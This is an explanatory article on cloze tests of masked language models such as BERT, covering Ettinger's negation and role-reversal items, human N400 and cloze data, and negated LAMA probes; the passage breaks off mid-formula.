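# Negation and role-reversal tests of masked language models

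## What is a cloze test, and how does a masked language model answer one?

In a cloze test, the test-taker supplies a missing word from its context. Psychologists have long given such tests to people. A masked language model can also take them, because it is a neural network that learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. The best-known masked language model is BERT, which researchers at Google introduced in 2018. In *What BERT is not*, the linguist Ettinger (2019) tested BERT on sentences from psychologists' experiments. Some of her items add "not" to a sentence, while others keep the words but swap who does the action and who it is done to.

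Her simplest items are pairs such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". BERT-large, the bigger of the two versions she tested, gave the highest probabilities to these words, in descending order:

| Context | Five most probable words |
|---|---|
| A robin is a ___ | bird, robin, person, hunter, pigeon |
| A robin is not a ___ | robin, bird, penguin, man, fly |

"Bird" makes the first sentence true and the second false, yet it stays near the top of both lists. In the second list, "robin" has moved into first place, which makes the sentence a contradiction, and below "bird" come "penguin", "man" and "fly", each of which makes the sentence true. How much of this change counts as sensitivity to the "not" depends on the measure, and understanding the measures requires knowing how BERT produces its list.

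### How BERT learns to fill a blank

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the network on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They first split the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. They then picked 15 per cent of the tokens in each stretch of text at random and trained the network to predict them. A mask marker replaced 80 per cent of the chosen tokens. In their example, where the chosen word is "hairy", "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is" followed by the marker. A random word replaced another 10 per cent ("my dog is apple"), and the remaining 10 per cent stayed the same. They did not mask every chosen token because the marker never appears in the text that BERT later handles in applications, and a network trained only on markers would be badly prepared for that text.

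The network passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. Each layer updates a vector (a list of numbers) for every position, drawing on all the other positions. From the final vector at the chosen position, an output layer computes one score for every entry in the vocabulary. The scores can be any number, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

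$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $c$ is the context, $z_w$ is the score of word $w$, and $V$ is the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Within a single context the denominator is the same for all words, so the raw scores are enough to show whether "bird" or "tree" is more probable. Comparing one word across two contexts, as the role-reversal items require, requires the probabilities because the denominator changes with the context.

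Training then penalises a low probability for the hidden word $w^*$. The penalty is

$$-\log p(w^* \mid c)$$

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gives the hidden word a probability of .5, and 4.61 if it gives a probability of .01. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average penalty and repeats this for a million steps. The target is always the word in the original text, so the truth of the completed sentence matters only to the extent that writers tend to write true things.

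### Why the blank comes last

A left-to-right language model, such as OpenAI's GPT, predicts each word from the earlier words only. BERT uses the later words as well. Ordinary next-word training would not work for BERT, because a network with many layers and access to both sides would have indirect access to the word it was predicting, which would make the prediction trivial. Devlin and colleagues avoided this by hiding the words that BERT had to predict.

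The difference makes it hard to compare results from the two kinds of model. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) gave BERT sentences such as "the game that the guard hates ___ bad" and compared its scores for "is" and "are". He took the sentences from three earlier studies of left-to-right models. In two of those studies, the model chose a verb using only the words before it, while BERT had the whole sentence apart from the verb. In the third, Marvin and Linzen, who wrote the "guard" sentence, scored the complete sentence with each verb. Goldberg warned that his figures were not directly comparable with the earlier ones, partly because BERT had access to the words on both sides. Ettinger's items avoid most of this difficulty because the blank comes at the end, so both kinds of model can use all the relevant words.

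The exact input for the negated robin sentence, with BERT's three special markers in capitals, is:

> CLS A robin is not a MASK . SEP

In the software, each marker is written in square brackets. CLS opens every input in BERT's training, and Ettinger follows Goldberg in adding it so that the test resembles that training. MASK holds the place of the missing word. SEP is a separator, which BERT needs because it was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

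Ettinger added a full stop and a separator after the blank to give BERT the best possible chance, and she describes them as one advantage she allowed a bidirectional model. The full stop means that a single word has to finish the sentence. Without it, "A robin is a ___" could continue with an adjective such as "small" or "common" before the noun. A left-to-right model has no equivalent hint, so the two set-ups are close but not identical.

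BERT fills a single mask with a single token, so it cannot fill one with a word that is split into several tokens. Ettinger therefore removed items whose expected word was not a single token. Goldberg had done the same, removing 23,368 of the 152,300 sentence pairs in one of his sets. All the removed pairs involved "swims" or "admires".

### Cloze probability and surprisal

Taylor (1953), in *Cloze Procedure*, introduced the cloze test to measure how readable a text is. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, adapted it to measure how strongly people expect a word. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply it for a given blank. If 60 out of 100 people write "bird", its cloze probability is .6. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used a collection of 3,085 English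 sentence openings, each with at least 100 human answers. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", the five most common human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp".

Surprisal expresses the same kind of information on a logarithmic scale:

$$S(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid c)$$

A word that is certain to come has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with probability one half has 1 bit, and a word with probability 1 in 1,000 has about 10 bits. *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) proposed surprisal, given the preceding words, as a measure of the effort a word requires of a reader. *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) proved that surprisal equals how much the reader must revise the probabilities of the sentence's possible structures after seeing the word, provided nothing outside the sentence changes at the same moment. BERT's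 training penalty has the same form, except that it uses a different logarithm base and context on both sides of the word. Masked training therefore means lowering the average surprisal of hidden words.

Human cloze data give poor estimates of high surprisals. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) illustrates the problem with two pairs of probabilities. Surprisal changes as much between .0001 and .0099 as between .01 and .99, because both are 99-fold increases in probability. But more often than not, 40 participants will produce neither the .0001 word nor the .0099 word. Both words then get a cloze probability of zero, for which surprisal is undefined. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, had roughly 40 to 90 answers per blank and had to assign a small probability to the words nobody produced. A softmax gives every word in the vocabulary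 some probability, so a model's surprisal is always defined.

Human cloze probabilities and model probabilities are also on different scales. Ettinger treats human cloze answers as the best available standard for what a context leads people to expect, but cautions that they are not directly comparable with a model's probabilities and compares them only loosely. Jacobs and Grobol measured the mismatch for Pythia, a family of left-to-right models. The best-fitting model gave a probability of only about .25 to words that about three in four people supplied. When a model separates good completions from bad ones less sharply than people do, part of the difference may therefore come from a general tendency to spread probability thinly, rather than from a weakness with negation or roles. Jacobs and Grobol did not test BERT, so it is still unclear how large that part is for BERT.

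### Minimal pairs and the ways of scoring them

A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 of them for English grammar, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and counts a model as correct when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. This comparison is fair only if the two sentences match in length and wording, because long sentences and sentences with rare words tend to get low probabilities regardless of grammar. The robin sentences differ in length by one word, "not", but this doesn't affect the test because it compares the probabilities of two candidate words for the same blank, not of whole sentences.

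Ettinger scores the answers in two main ways. One is top-k accuracy, the share of contexts in which the expected word is among the model's k most probable words, which she reports for k = 1 and k = 5. The expected word is normally the one people most often supply, but for the negation items she judges by truth instead. "A robin is a ___" counts as correct even at k = 1 because "bird" is the most probable word. She computes no accuracy for "A robin is not a ___" because thousands of nouns would make the sentence true and none of them is the expected one.

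Her other measure, completion sensitivity, can be used even when an item has no single right answer. For negation, it is the share of items in which the true completion is more probable than the false one. For example, "A robin is not a ___" counts if "tree" is more probable than "bird". For role reversal, it is the share of items in which a verb is more probable in the context that suits it than in the same context with the roles swapped. On some of the sets, she also applies a stricter version that counts an item only if the gap between the two probabilities exceeds .01.

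The two measures can disagree. Take an invented item, "the farmer saw which mouse the cat had ___", with "caught" as the expected word, and its reversal, "the farmer saw which cat the mouse had ___". Two imaginary models respond as follows (all the numbers are invented too):

| | Probability of "caught", normal roles | Its rank there | Probability of "caught", roles reversed | Top-5 accuracy | Completion sensitivity |
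|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .04 | 7th | .005 | fails | passes |
| Model B | .40 | 1st | .45 | passes | fails |

Model A ranks six other verbs above "caught", the verb people expect, but swapping the cat and the mouse cuts the probability of "caught" to an eighth, and the difference of .035 exceeds even the stricter threshold. Model B produces "caught" just as readily when the mouse is the hunter, so an association between "cat", "mouse" and "caught" would be enough to explain its success on the normal sentence. Only Model A's predictions depend on the roles in the right way, though Model B would look better at tracking roles if we measured only accuracy on the normal sentence.

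A cruder measure is the answer-change rate, the share of pairs in which adding a negation changes the model's first answer, whether or not the new answer is true. BERT-large's robin pair counts as a change because the answer goes from "bird" to "robin", even though "A robin is not a robin" is false.

### Why use sentences from human experiments?

One advantage of cloze tests is that they require no further training. A common alternative is to train a small classifier on a network's internal vectors or on labelled sentences. Warstadt and colleagues observe that the labelled-sentence method cannot separate what the network had already learned from what it learned during the extra training. With a cloze item, BERT does only what its original training prepared it to do. Most users train BERT further on a task of their own before using it, but Ettinger argues that the effects of the original training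 most need examining, because that training seems to be what makes BERT adapt so easily to many tasks.

The other attraction of these sentences is that experimenters wrote them so that a correct prediction depends on a particular kind of information. Completing "A robin is a ___" requires knowing what category robins belong to, and choosing correctly between "bird" and "tree" for "A robin is not a ___" also requires taking account of the negation. Ettinger contrasts this with LAMBADA, a dataset in which a model must predict the last word of a passage. LAMBADA is difficult, but one can't tell from a wrong answer which kind of information the model failed to use. She also picked experiments in which people's early brain responses had been insensitive to information that their unhurried cloze answers reflected, because she reasoned that a model that uses only part of the context should get such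 items wrong. Her sets of hand-made items are small, however, with 136 for negation and 88 for role reversal, and she asks for caution in drawing conclusions from them because other wordings might give different results.

Ettinger took her test items from human experiments, which supply well-controlled sentences and a standard for good answers. She says early in the paper that she was not testing whether language models are psychologically plausible. She scores a model against the completions that fit the whole context, so it would not pass just by sharing the insensitivity of people's early brain responses. Other researchers do use models as stand-ins for human readers. Nair and Oh, for instance, found that surprisal from GPT-2, a left-to-right model, predicted reading times better than cloze data did on four of six measures.

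## How do people respond to the same sentences?

Within half a second of reading a word, people's brains react to how well it fits what came before. Given more time, people can decide whether the sentence is true or say which word they would have written. In the experiments that supplied Ettinger's sentences, the early brain reactions did not match these slower answers.

### The N400 and cloze probability

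The early reaction is the N400, a negative shift in the electrical activity at the scalp that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a meaningful word appears. Kutas and Hillyard reported it in 1980, using sentences with odd endings such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". The shift was larger for "socks" than for a sensible ending, and larger for strongly odd endings than for mildly odd ones. A sensible last word in larger type did not produce it, so the N400 is not a reaction to every unusual feature of a word.

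The N400 is large by default and shrinks when the context supports the word, as Michaelov and Bergen (2020) explain in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* Expecting a different word does not in itself make the response larger. Kuperberg (2016) describes the N400 as the retrieval of the features of a word's meaning that the context has not already activated. Surprisal is a natural counterpart in a language model because it, too, depends only on the probability of the word that appeared, not on how the model divides the remaining probability among other words.

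Words with higher cloze probabilities usually produce smaller N400s, and some researchers have found a correlation of over 90 per cent between the two. But Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021), in *So Cloze yet so Far*, give several reasons why the two might not always correspond. People give their cloze answers after reading the whole context, so processes that occur after the N400 may influence their answers. Each person also gives only their top answer, so a word that many people half expect can have a cloze probability of zero. And people may not use the same predictions to produce a word as to understand one.

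One example is "Jack studied medicine in a university and works as a ___ now". People usually answer "doctor", while "patient" and "tenant" both have a cloze probability of zero, and readers judged them equally implausible. Yet "patient" produced a smaller N400 than "tenant". Two language models gave lower surprisal to related words like "patient" than to unrelated ones, so "patient" may simply have been slightly more predictable, by too little for a cloze test to detect. This doesn't explain role reversal, where the cloze answers change but the N400 does not.

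### When "not" leaves the early response unchanged

Ettinger's robin sentences go back to *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (Fischler, Bloom and colleagues, 1983). The experimenters built sentences from 18 subject nouns and 9 category nouns and presented them in three parts, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle". They recorded the response to the category noun at the end, and participants indicated by hand whether each sentence was true or false. The right answer was "true" half of the time, and individual sentences appeared repeatedly.

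With two kinds of sentence and two kinds of ending, the design separates truth from word association:

| Sentence | True? | Do the nouns belong together? | Early negative response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | yes | yes | smaller |
| A robin is a tree | no | no | larger |
| A robin is not a bird | no | yes | smaller |
| A robin is not a tree | yes | no | larger |

In the affirmative sentences, "tree" is both unrelated to "robin" and false, so either factor could drive the response. In the negative sentences, "tree" is still unrelated to "robin" but makes the sentence true. Between about 250 and 450 milliseconds after the category noun appeared, the response to these sentences was larger for "tree", which matches the weaker association and not the truth of the sentence. The participants could not have done their task by association alone, since adding "not" reverses the correct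 answer while the nouns stay the same.

Fischler and colleagues took this as support for a two-step model of negation. On this model, a reader represents "A sparrow is not a vehicle" as a supposition inside a denial:

$$\text{false}\,[\,\text{is-a}(\text{sparrow}, \text{vehicle})\,]$$

In this model, a reader judging "A sparrow is not a vehicle" first compares the inner supposition, "A sparrow is a vehicle", with what they know about sparrows. Only then do they apply the denial and arrive at "true". Response times in similar tasks had already suggested this order. People take longer to judge negative sentences than affirmative ones. They are also slower on false affirmative sentences than on true ones, but slower on true negative sentences than on false ones. According to the model, a mismatch in the first comparison adds time, and applying the denial adds more. The early brain response would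 then come from the first comparison.

A simpler explanation, though, is that "robin" may make "bird" easier to retrieve wherever the two words appear. The response to "bird" would then be small whether or not the reader had first understood "A robin is a bird". The experiment shows that "not" didn't change the early response to these words, but it can't show that readers had formed a complete affirmative thought by then.

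### When "not" changes the early response

"A robin is not a tree" is also a strange thing to say. People normally deny things that somebody might have believed, as in "A whale is not a fish", but nobody is likely to think a robin is a tree. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, tested whether this oddity, rather than negation itself, caused the earlier result.

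The experimenters wrote 320 sets of four sentences, and 30 students rated the sentences for truth and for how natural they would be in a real conversation. After discarding sets with unclear truth values, they kept the 120 whose true negated version sounded most natural and the 120 whose true negated version sounded least natural. Another 28 students then read the sentences one word at a time while electrodes recorded their responses. Four recordings were too noisy to use, so the analysis covers 24 students. The readers did not have to judge truth, and the critical word came in the middle of the sentence.

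Each critical word appeared in both an affirmative and a negated sentence. "Dangerous", for example, makes "scuba-diving is very dangerous" false and "scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" true, given proper equipment. If the early response took no account of "not", the N400 to "dangerous" would be larger than the N400 to "safe" in both. The table shows the negated sentences, with average ratings for all the sentences of each kind on a scale from 1 to 5:

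| Example | Truth | Naturalness | N400 to the last word shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous | 4.52 | 3.90 | smaller |
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very safe | 1.39 | 1.36 | larger |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous | 4.77 | 1.93 | larger |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very safe | 1.25 | 1.26 | larger |

In the natural set, false words produced larger N400s than true ones, and the difference was about the same with and without "not". The test for a difference between affirmative and negated sentences gave an F value of 0.012, compared with 16.46 for the effect of truth. (F compares the variation between conditions with the background variation, so a value near zero means no sign of an effect.) In the unnatural set, truth affected the N400 in affirmative sentences but had no reliable effect in negated ones.

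The two-step model had predicted a larger N400 for true negated sentences in both sets, but neither set produced one. So readers can take "not" into account within the first half-second, at least when there is a good reason to use it. The ratings suggest that the N400 depended on more than whether a sentence was true. "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" is true, but it produced the same response as a false sentence. Nieuwland and Kuperberg propose that readers expect a speaker to be informative as well as truthful, and so expect a word like "comfortable" or "cheap" after "Bulletproof vests aren't very".

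This differs from the robin sentences, where the true word produced a larger response than the false one instead of an equal one. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suspect that the association between "robin" and "bird" is stronger than any between "vests" and "safe", and that it dominated the early response in 1983. But the 1983 experiment also repeated its sentences more and required a true-or-false decision, and they accept that people may process negation in two stages under some conditions. Their result is therefore evidence against the two-step model as a general account of negation, but readers may still do something like it with bare sentences such as "A robin is not a tree".

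Later experiments have not settled the matter. Readers' N400s also shifted when experimenters placed negative sentences in short discourses where the negation changed what was likely to come next. But *Informative Use of Negation* reports that the N400 was insensitive to "not" even when participants had to guess the meanings of made-up words, a task in which learning what a word does *not* mean is very useful. Besides being informative, a negation may need to make a particular word more predictable, which neither "not a tree" nor "not a bird" does.

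Ettinger added some of Nieuwland and Kuperberg's sentences to her negation set, so that she could test BERT on natural negation as well.

### Who served whom?

The role-reversal sentences come from an experiment by Wing-Yee Chow and colleagues. One context was "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___", and its pair swapped "customer" and "waitress". "Served" fits the first context but not the second, because waitresses serve customers. People's cloze answers reflected this difference. Over the items that Ettinger kept, the average cloze probability of a verb was .233 lower when the roles were wrong for it, but the N400 to the verb was about the same in both contexts.

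The N400 did change when the experimenters replaced one of the nouns. "Evicted" produced a smaller N400 after "which tenant the landlord had" than after "which realtor the landlord had". So readers were using the nouns to predict the verb, but they did not use the information about who did what soon enough to affect the prediction. Chow, Momma and colleagues (2016) summarise the finding in *Prediction as memory retrieval*: initial predictions depend on the meanings of a verb's arguments (the nouns that name the participants in the action) and not on their roles.

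In the "bag-of-arguments" mechanism, as Kim, Oines and Sikos (2015) describe it, the reader first identifies the arguments in the clause and then activates verbs associated with them in memory. If the arguments are "waitress" and "customer", "served" comes to mind whichever of them is the subject. Information about roles affects the prediction only later.

An even simpler mechanism would treat the whole sentence as a bag of words. A second experiment tested this by again replacing one of the arguments, but mentioning the missing noun elsewhere in the sentence, outside the verb's clause. The replacement still affected the N400, so having the right noun somewhere in the sentence was not enough. The experimenters acknowledged that they could not tell whether a noun had to be an argument of the verb or only had to be in the same clause.

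In *Generating and Measuring Predictions in Language Processing*, Nakamura (2023) analysed cloze answers that people gave under time pressure and concluded that roles can affect the N400 when the context strongly suggests a different verb that fits those roles. On this view, early predictions are mostly insensitive to roles but can be partially sensitive under the right conditions.

Kim and Osterhout (2005) had found a similar effect by changing the verb rather than the nouns. "The hearty meal was devoured" is fine, while "The hearty meal was devouring" makes the meal do the eating. The verb in the second kind of sentence produced an N400 no larger than in normal passive sentences. In a follow-up experiment, they used subjects and verbs that were unrelated, as in "The unpleasant cough syrup was witnessing", and the N400 increased. The close fit between "meal" and "devour" was apparently enough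 to keep the N400 small, even though the grammar gave the meal the wrong role.

### Which human response do model probabilities resemble?

On ordinary sentences, some models predict the N400 better than people's cloze answers do. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen compared the two using recordings from a British experiment with 334 participants. They removed words with a cloze probability of zero, which would have put the cloze data at a disadvantage, and words missing from any of the models' vocabularies. This left 15,551 individual responses to words in 94 sentences. They cut each sentence off before the target word, so even the masked models were given only the earlier words.

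They then used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to measure how well each set of surprisals accounted for the size of the N400. A lower AIC indicates a better fit, after a penalty for complexity. An AIC difference of $\Delta$ between two statistical models corresponds to an evidence ratio of $e^{\Delta/2}$ in favour of the lower-scoring one. A difference of 2 or less means the two have similar support, and a difference of 4 or more is considerable.

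| Source of surprisal | Average probability of the word | AIC relative to human cloze | Evidence ratio against cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloze answers | .631 | 0 | 1 |
| BERT | .317 | −1.4 | 1.97 |
| ALBERT | .298 | −6.5 | 25.98 |
| RoBERTa | .495 | −8.4 | 68.18 |
| GPT-3 | .526 | −11.4 | 300.89 |

ALBERT and RoBERTa are later masked models similar in design to BERT, and GPT-3 is a left-to-right model. All three fitted the N400 clearly better than cloze did, and adding the cloze data to their surprisals did not improve the fit. BERT's advantage over cloze was too small to count. BERT and the cloze data each explained part of the N400 that the other did not. The older GPT-2 fitted the N400 worse than cloze did.

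In the first column of numbers, BERT, like Pythia, gives expected words less probability than people's answers do. For the same words in the same contexts, its average probability was about half the human cloze probability, although the sentences were not designed to vary in negation or in who did what. Because of that design, a model that fits the N400 closely over 94 sentences like these could still differ from it whenever someone adds "not" or swaps two nouns.

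Michaelov and Bergen used sentences closer to the relevant cases, taken from eleven N400 experiments, including both of Kim and Osterhout's. They ran these through two recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads one word at a time from left to right, and tested whether surprisal differed between the same conditions as the N400. It did in most of the experiments, but there were also cases where only surprisal differed and cases where only the N400 did.

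With Kim and Osterhout's sentences, surprisal in both networks was lowest for verbs that fitted their subjects, as in "The murder had been witnessed", higher for "The murder had been witnessing", and highest when the subject of "witnessing" was cough syrup (p < .001 for all differences). People's N400s were larger only in the cough syrup condition. So the networks, like people, were sensitive to whether the words were related, but their surprisal also rose when the role, or at least the verb form, was wrong. It's hard to tell which caused the rise, because the two change together in these items.

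Words such as "few" and "rarely" gave the opposite mismatch. In "Prosecutors accuse defendants", "defendants" is a typical object and produces a small N400. Urbach and Kutas (2010) found that the N400 shrank less for typical objects when the sentence began with "few" rather than "most", or contained "rarely" rather than "often". Surprisal showed no significant difference in either network (p-values between .107 and .367). This suggests that these networks were even less sensitive to partly negative words than the early human response was, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no effect.

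Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) made a similar comparison with newer models, including BERT and RoBERTa, in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*. For each pair of contexts, they subtracted the verb's surprisal in the plausible context from its surprisal in the implausible one. If the models matched the human N400, this difference would be large when the experimenters replaced a noun and small when they swapped the nouns or changed "devoured" to "devouring". Every model showed a smaller difference for swapped nouns than for replaced ones. But "devouring" produced the largest difference of all, though the human N400 shows little or no effect there. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models may represent "devoured" and "devouring" as separate vocabulary items, which would give them a cue that people don't use in the same way.

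The smallest version of GPT-2 matched the N400 most closely on swapped nouns. It was not sensitive to the swap but responded clearly when a noun was replaced. The larger models distinguished the swapped sentences better, which makes them more like people who have had time to think.

No single human response therefore works as a comparison for all of these probabilities. BERT's high probability for "bird" after "A robin is not a" resembles the early response that Fischler and colleagues recorded, but a model that registers a role swap differs from people's N400s, which often don't change when roles are swapped. Similar outputs may also have different causes. People's early responses may not reflect roles because people have had too little time to use them, whereas BERT has no such time limit.

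People also correct their first response. When Mandarin readers read a sentence in which a thief arrests a policeman, the N400 to "arrest" was small, as in the English experiments. The N400 was larger when "that evening" came before the verb, apparently because the extra time let the roles affect the prediction. Sometimes the correction comes after the word instead. The verb in "For breakfast the eggs would only eat" had only a weak effect on the N400, but it produced a clear P600, a later positive wave. BERT has no comparable second stage after it computes its probabilities, so the probability of "bird" doesn't change.

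## Does BERT change its answer when "not" is added?

Adding "not" to a sentence often changes BERT's top answer, but not reliably in the way its meaning requires. In Ettinger's simplest negated sentences, both sizes of BERT gave the false word a higher probability than the true one every time. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, negated more than 40,000 factual sentences and found less uniform results.

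### The simple sentences

For her simple set, Ettinger used the 18 subject nouns and 9 category nouns from the 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues, but replaced "bass" with "salmon" because "bass" is ambiguous. Each subject appears in an affirmative and a negated sentence, and each sentence has two endings, the subject's category and an unrelated one. This gives 18 × 2 × 2 = 72 items. The score depends on which of the two endings has the higher probability, so the 72 items yield 36 comparisons, half affirmative and half negated.

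| | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative: true word more probable than false word | 100% | 100% |
| Negated: true word more probable than false word | 0% | 0% |
| Affirmative: right category among the top five words | 100% | 100% |
| Affirmative: right category in first place | 38.9% (7 of 18) | 44.4% (8 of 18) |

In the affirmative sentences, BERT always gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one, and the difference was more than .01 in all but one comparison, which was in BERT-base. The right category was BERT's top prediction in fewer than half of the sentences. In the rest, the top prediction was the subject noun itself, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which Ettinger points out is true but not very likely or informative.

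A model that chose between the two endings at random would score about 50 per cent on the negated sentences. A score of zero means something more specific: the same word won in all 18 pairs, with and without "not". BERT-large's lists show how much else stayed the same:

| Context | Five most probable words |
|---|---|
| A daisy is a ___ | daisy, rose, flower, berry, tree |
| A daisy is not a ___ | daisy, rose, flower, lily, cherry |
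| A hammer is a ___ | hammer, tool, weapon, nail, device |
| A hammer is not a ___ | hammer, weapon, tool, gun, rock |
| A hammer is an ___ | object, instrument, axe, implement, explosive |
| A hammer is not an ___ | object, instrument, axe, animal, artifact |

In each pair, three of the five words remain when "not" is added. Not all of them are mistakes, since a daisy is not a rose. But "daisy" and "flower" both make the negated sentence false, and they still rank first and third.

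BERT's predictions do depend on other short words, such as "a" and "an". Ettinger needed versions of the "hammer" sentence with both articles because its unrelated category is "insect". In the table, every word after "a" begins with a consonant and every word after "an" begins with a vowel, so changing the article replaces the whole list. Adding "not" leaves most of the list in place. Ettinger found exceptions to the article pattern, such as "An ant is not a ant", but they were rare.

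However, an article directly restricts the spelling of the next word, so it is a useful clue almost every time it comes before a blank, whereas "not" still leaves thousands of possible nouns after "A hammer is not a". The articles show that BERT can use a short function word close to the blank, so it is unlikely that "not" has so little effect merely because it is short.

A model that chooses at random is very unlikely to favour the true word in none of the 18 negated sentences, but a score of zero doesn't prove that the underlying rate is zero. A model that favoured the true word in 15 per cent of such sentences would still miss it in all 18 about one time in twenty.

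Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, reran the test and got the same percentages for both sizes of BERT. This confirms Ettinger's calculations, but the rerun used no new test sentences. They also found that removing the full stop after the blank cut BERT's top-five accuracy on another of Ettinger's sets, which tests common-sense inference, from 52.9 to 3 per cent. They observed a similar trend on the negation and role-reversal sets.

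### More natural sentences

Ettinger's other 64 negation items come from 16 sentences by Nieuwland and Kuperberg, each with and without negation and with two possible endings. One of the natural sentences is "Most smokers find that quitting is very difficult", where the alternatives are "isn't" and "easy". The less natural ones include "Vitamins and proteins are very good", with "aren't" and "bad". The table gives the share of comparisons in which the true word was more probable:

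| | Natural, affirmative | Natural, negated | Less natural, affirmative | Less natural, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 0% |
| BERT-large | 75% | 100% | 75% | 0% |

BERT-large was right about every natural negated sentence and wrong about every less natural one. But each score is based on only eight comparisons, so a single sentence can change it by 12.5 percentage points.

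A high score on negated sentences is not enough to show that "not" made the difference. A model could favour "easy" after "quitting is very" and also after "quitting isn't very", and it would then be right about the negated sentence by luck. The affirmative and negated scores have to be read together. Let $A$ be the share of affirmative sentences in which the model favours the true word, and $N$ the same share for negated sentences. Let $r$ be the share of pairs in which it favours the true word both times, which requires its preference to switch, and let $w$ be the share in which its preference switches but is wrong both times. In the remaining pairs, the model favours the same word twice and is right exactly once. It follows that

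$$A + N - 1 = r - w$$

A model that ignored "not" would score 0 on this sum, and a model that always handled it correctly would score 1. On the simple set, both sizes of BERT score 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. On the natural sentences, BERT-base scores .5 and BERT-large scores .75 + 1 − 1 = .75. BERT-large's preference switched correctly in six of the eight pairs and stayed the same in the other two.

The less natural sentences give −.25 for both sizes of BERT. In six pairs, BERT favoured the same word with and without "not", just as it did with the robin and the daisy. In the other two, adding "not" (or changing "are" to "aren't") switched its preference, but it favoured the false word in both versions of each sentence.

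The same sum helps interpret the results for the other models that Lialin and colleagues tested on the simple set. Apart from BERT, only DistilBERT, a compressed version of it, scored zero on the negated sentences. RoBERTa-large favoured the true word in 33.3 per cent of the negated sentences, but in only 66.7 per cent of the affirmative ones. The two figures add up to 100, as they would for a model that ignored "not" completely. For the other models outside the BERT family, $A + N - 1$ ranges from about −.17 to .11, or from three pairs below zero to two pairs above it. Most of their apparent advantage over BERT on the negated sentences therefore reflects their weakness on the affirmative ones.

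Nieuwland and Kuperberg's readers also responded to truth in the natural negated sentences but not reliably in the unnatural ones. Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself explains BERT's success. She thinks it much more likely that statements like the natural ones appear more often in BERT's training text. This is plausible, but she did not count how often they appear.

BERT-large's five most probable words for two of the natural sentences suggest what kind of frequent pattern might be responsible:

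| Sentence | In both lists | Only after "is very" | Only after "isn't very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting, according to most smokers | easy, effective, difficult | dangerous, hard | attractive, successful |
| A fast food dinner on a first date | good, nice, romantic | common, attractive | appealing, exciting |

Nine of the ten words after "isn't very" are favourable, compared with six of the ten after "is very". English speakers often use "isn't very" with a favourable word as a mild criticism ("isn't very good"). A model that had learned only this habit would correctly put "easy" above "difficult" in the smoking sentence, but would wrongly put "good" above "bad" after "Vitamins and proteins aren't very". BERT-large's scores fit both outcomes, but with only two published pairs of lists, this explanation is just a possibility. Ettinger also notes that the lists contradict themselves. "Difficult"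 and "easy" appear together in both of the smoking lists, and "romantic" appears in both of the lists for the fast food dinner.

### Forty thousand negated facts

Kassner and Schütze started from LAMA, a collection of cloze sentences that test factual knowledge. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) to measure how many facts a language model could reproduce without further training. They took most of the facts from databases, where each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Dante, born in, Florence". For each relation they wrote a template, such as "X was born in Y", then filled in the subject and left the object blank.

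LAMA draws on four sources:

- Google-RE supplies places of birth, dates of birth and places of death from Wikipedia.
- T-REx supplies facts about 41 relations from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, with at most 1,000 facts per relation.
- ConceptNet supplies common-sense statements, such as "Ravens can fly".
- SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, supplies 305 questions that Petroni and colleagues rewrote as statements with a blank.

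Every answer is a single token, and the models choose from about 21,000 words that all their vocabularies have in common.

To make negated LAMA, Kassner and Schütze inserted a negation into each template or question by hand, so that "The theory of relativity was developed by ___" became "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___". ConceptNet's sentences for a given relation don't share a template, so the researchers kept only 2,996 of the 11,458 sentences, mainly very short ones and ones with set phrases such as "is a type of". They negated these automatically, using a hand-made dictionary of verbs.

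The result is 42,867 negated sentences, hundreds of times as many as in Ettinger's sets, but 39,566 of them come from Google-RE and T-REx, which use only 44 templates between them, one for each relation. The sentences are therefore less varied than a reader might expect from their number, and an awkward template can affect hundreds or thousands of them at once.

### Two ways to compare the answers

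Kassner and Schütze assumed that a sentence and its negation should not have the same correct answer, so they used two measures of how similar a model's answers to the two sentences were. The simpler one is the percentage of pairs with the same first answer, which is 100 minus the answer-change rate.

The other measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the whole vocabulary. With $n$ words, and $d_i$ as the difference between word $i$'s rank in the original sentence and its rank in the negated one, the correlation is

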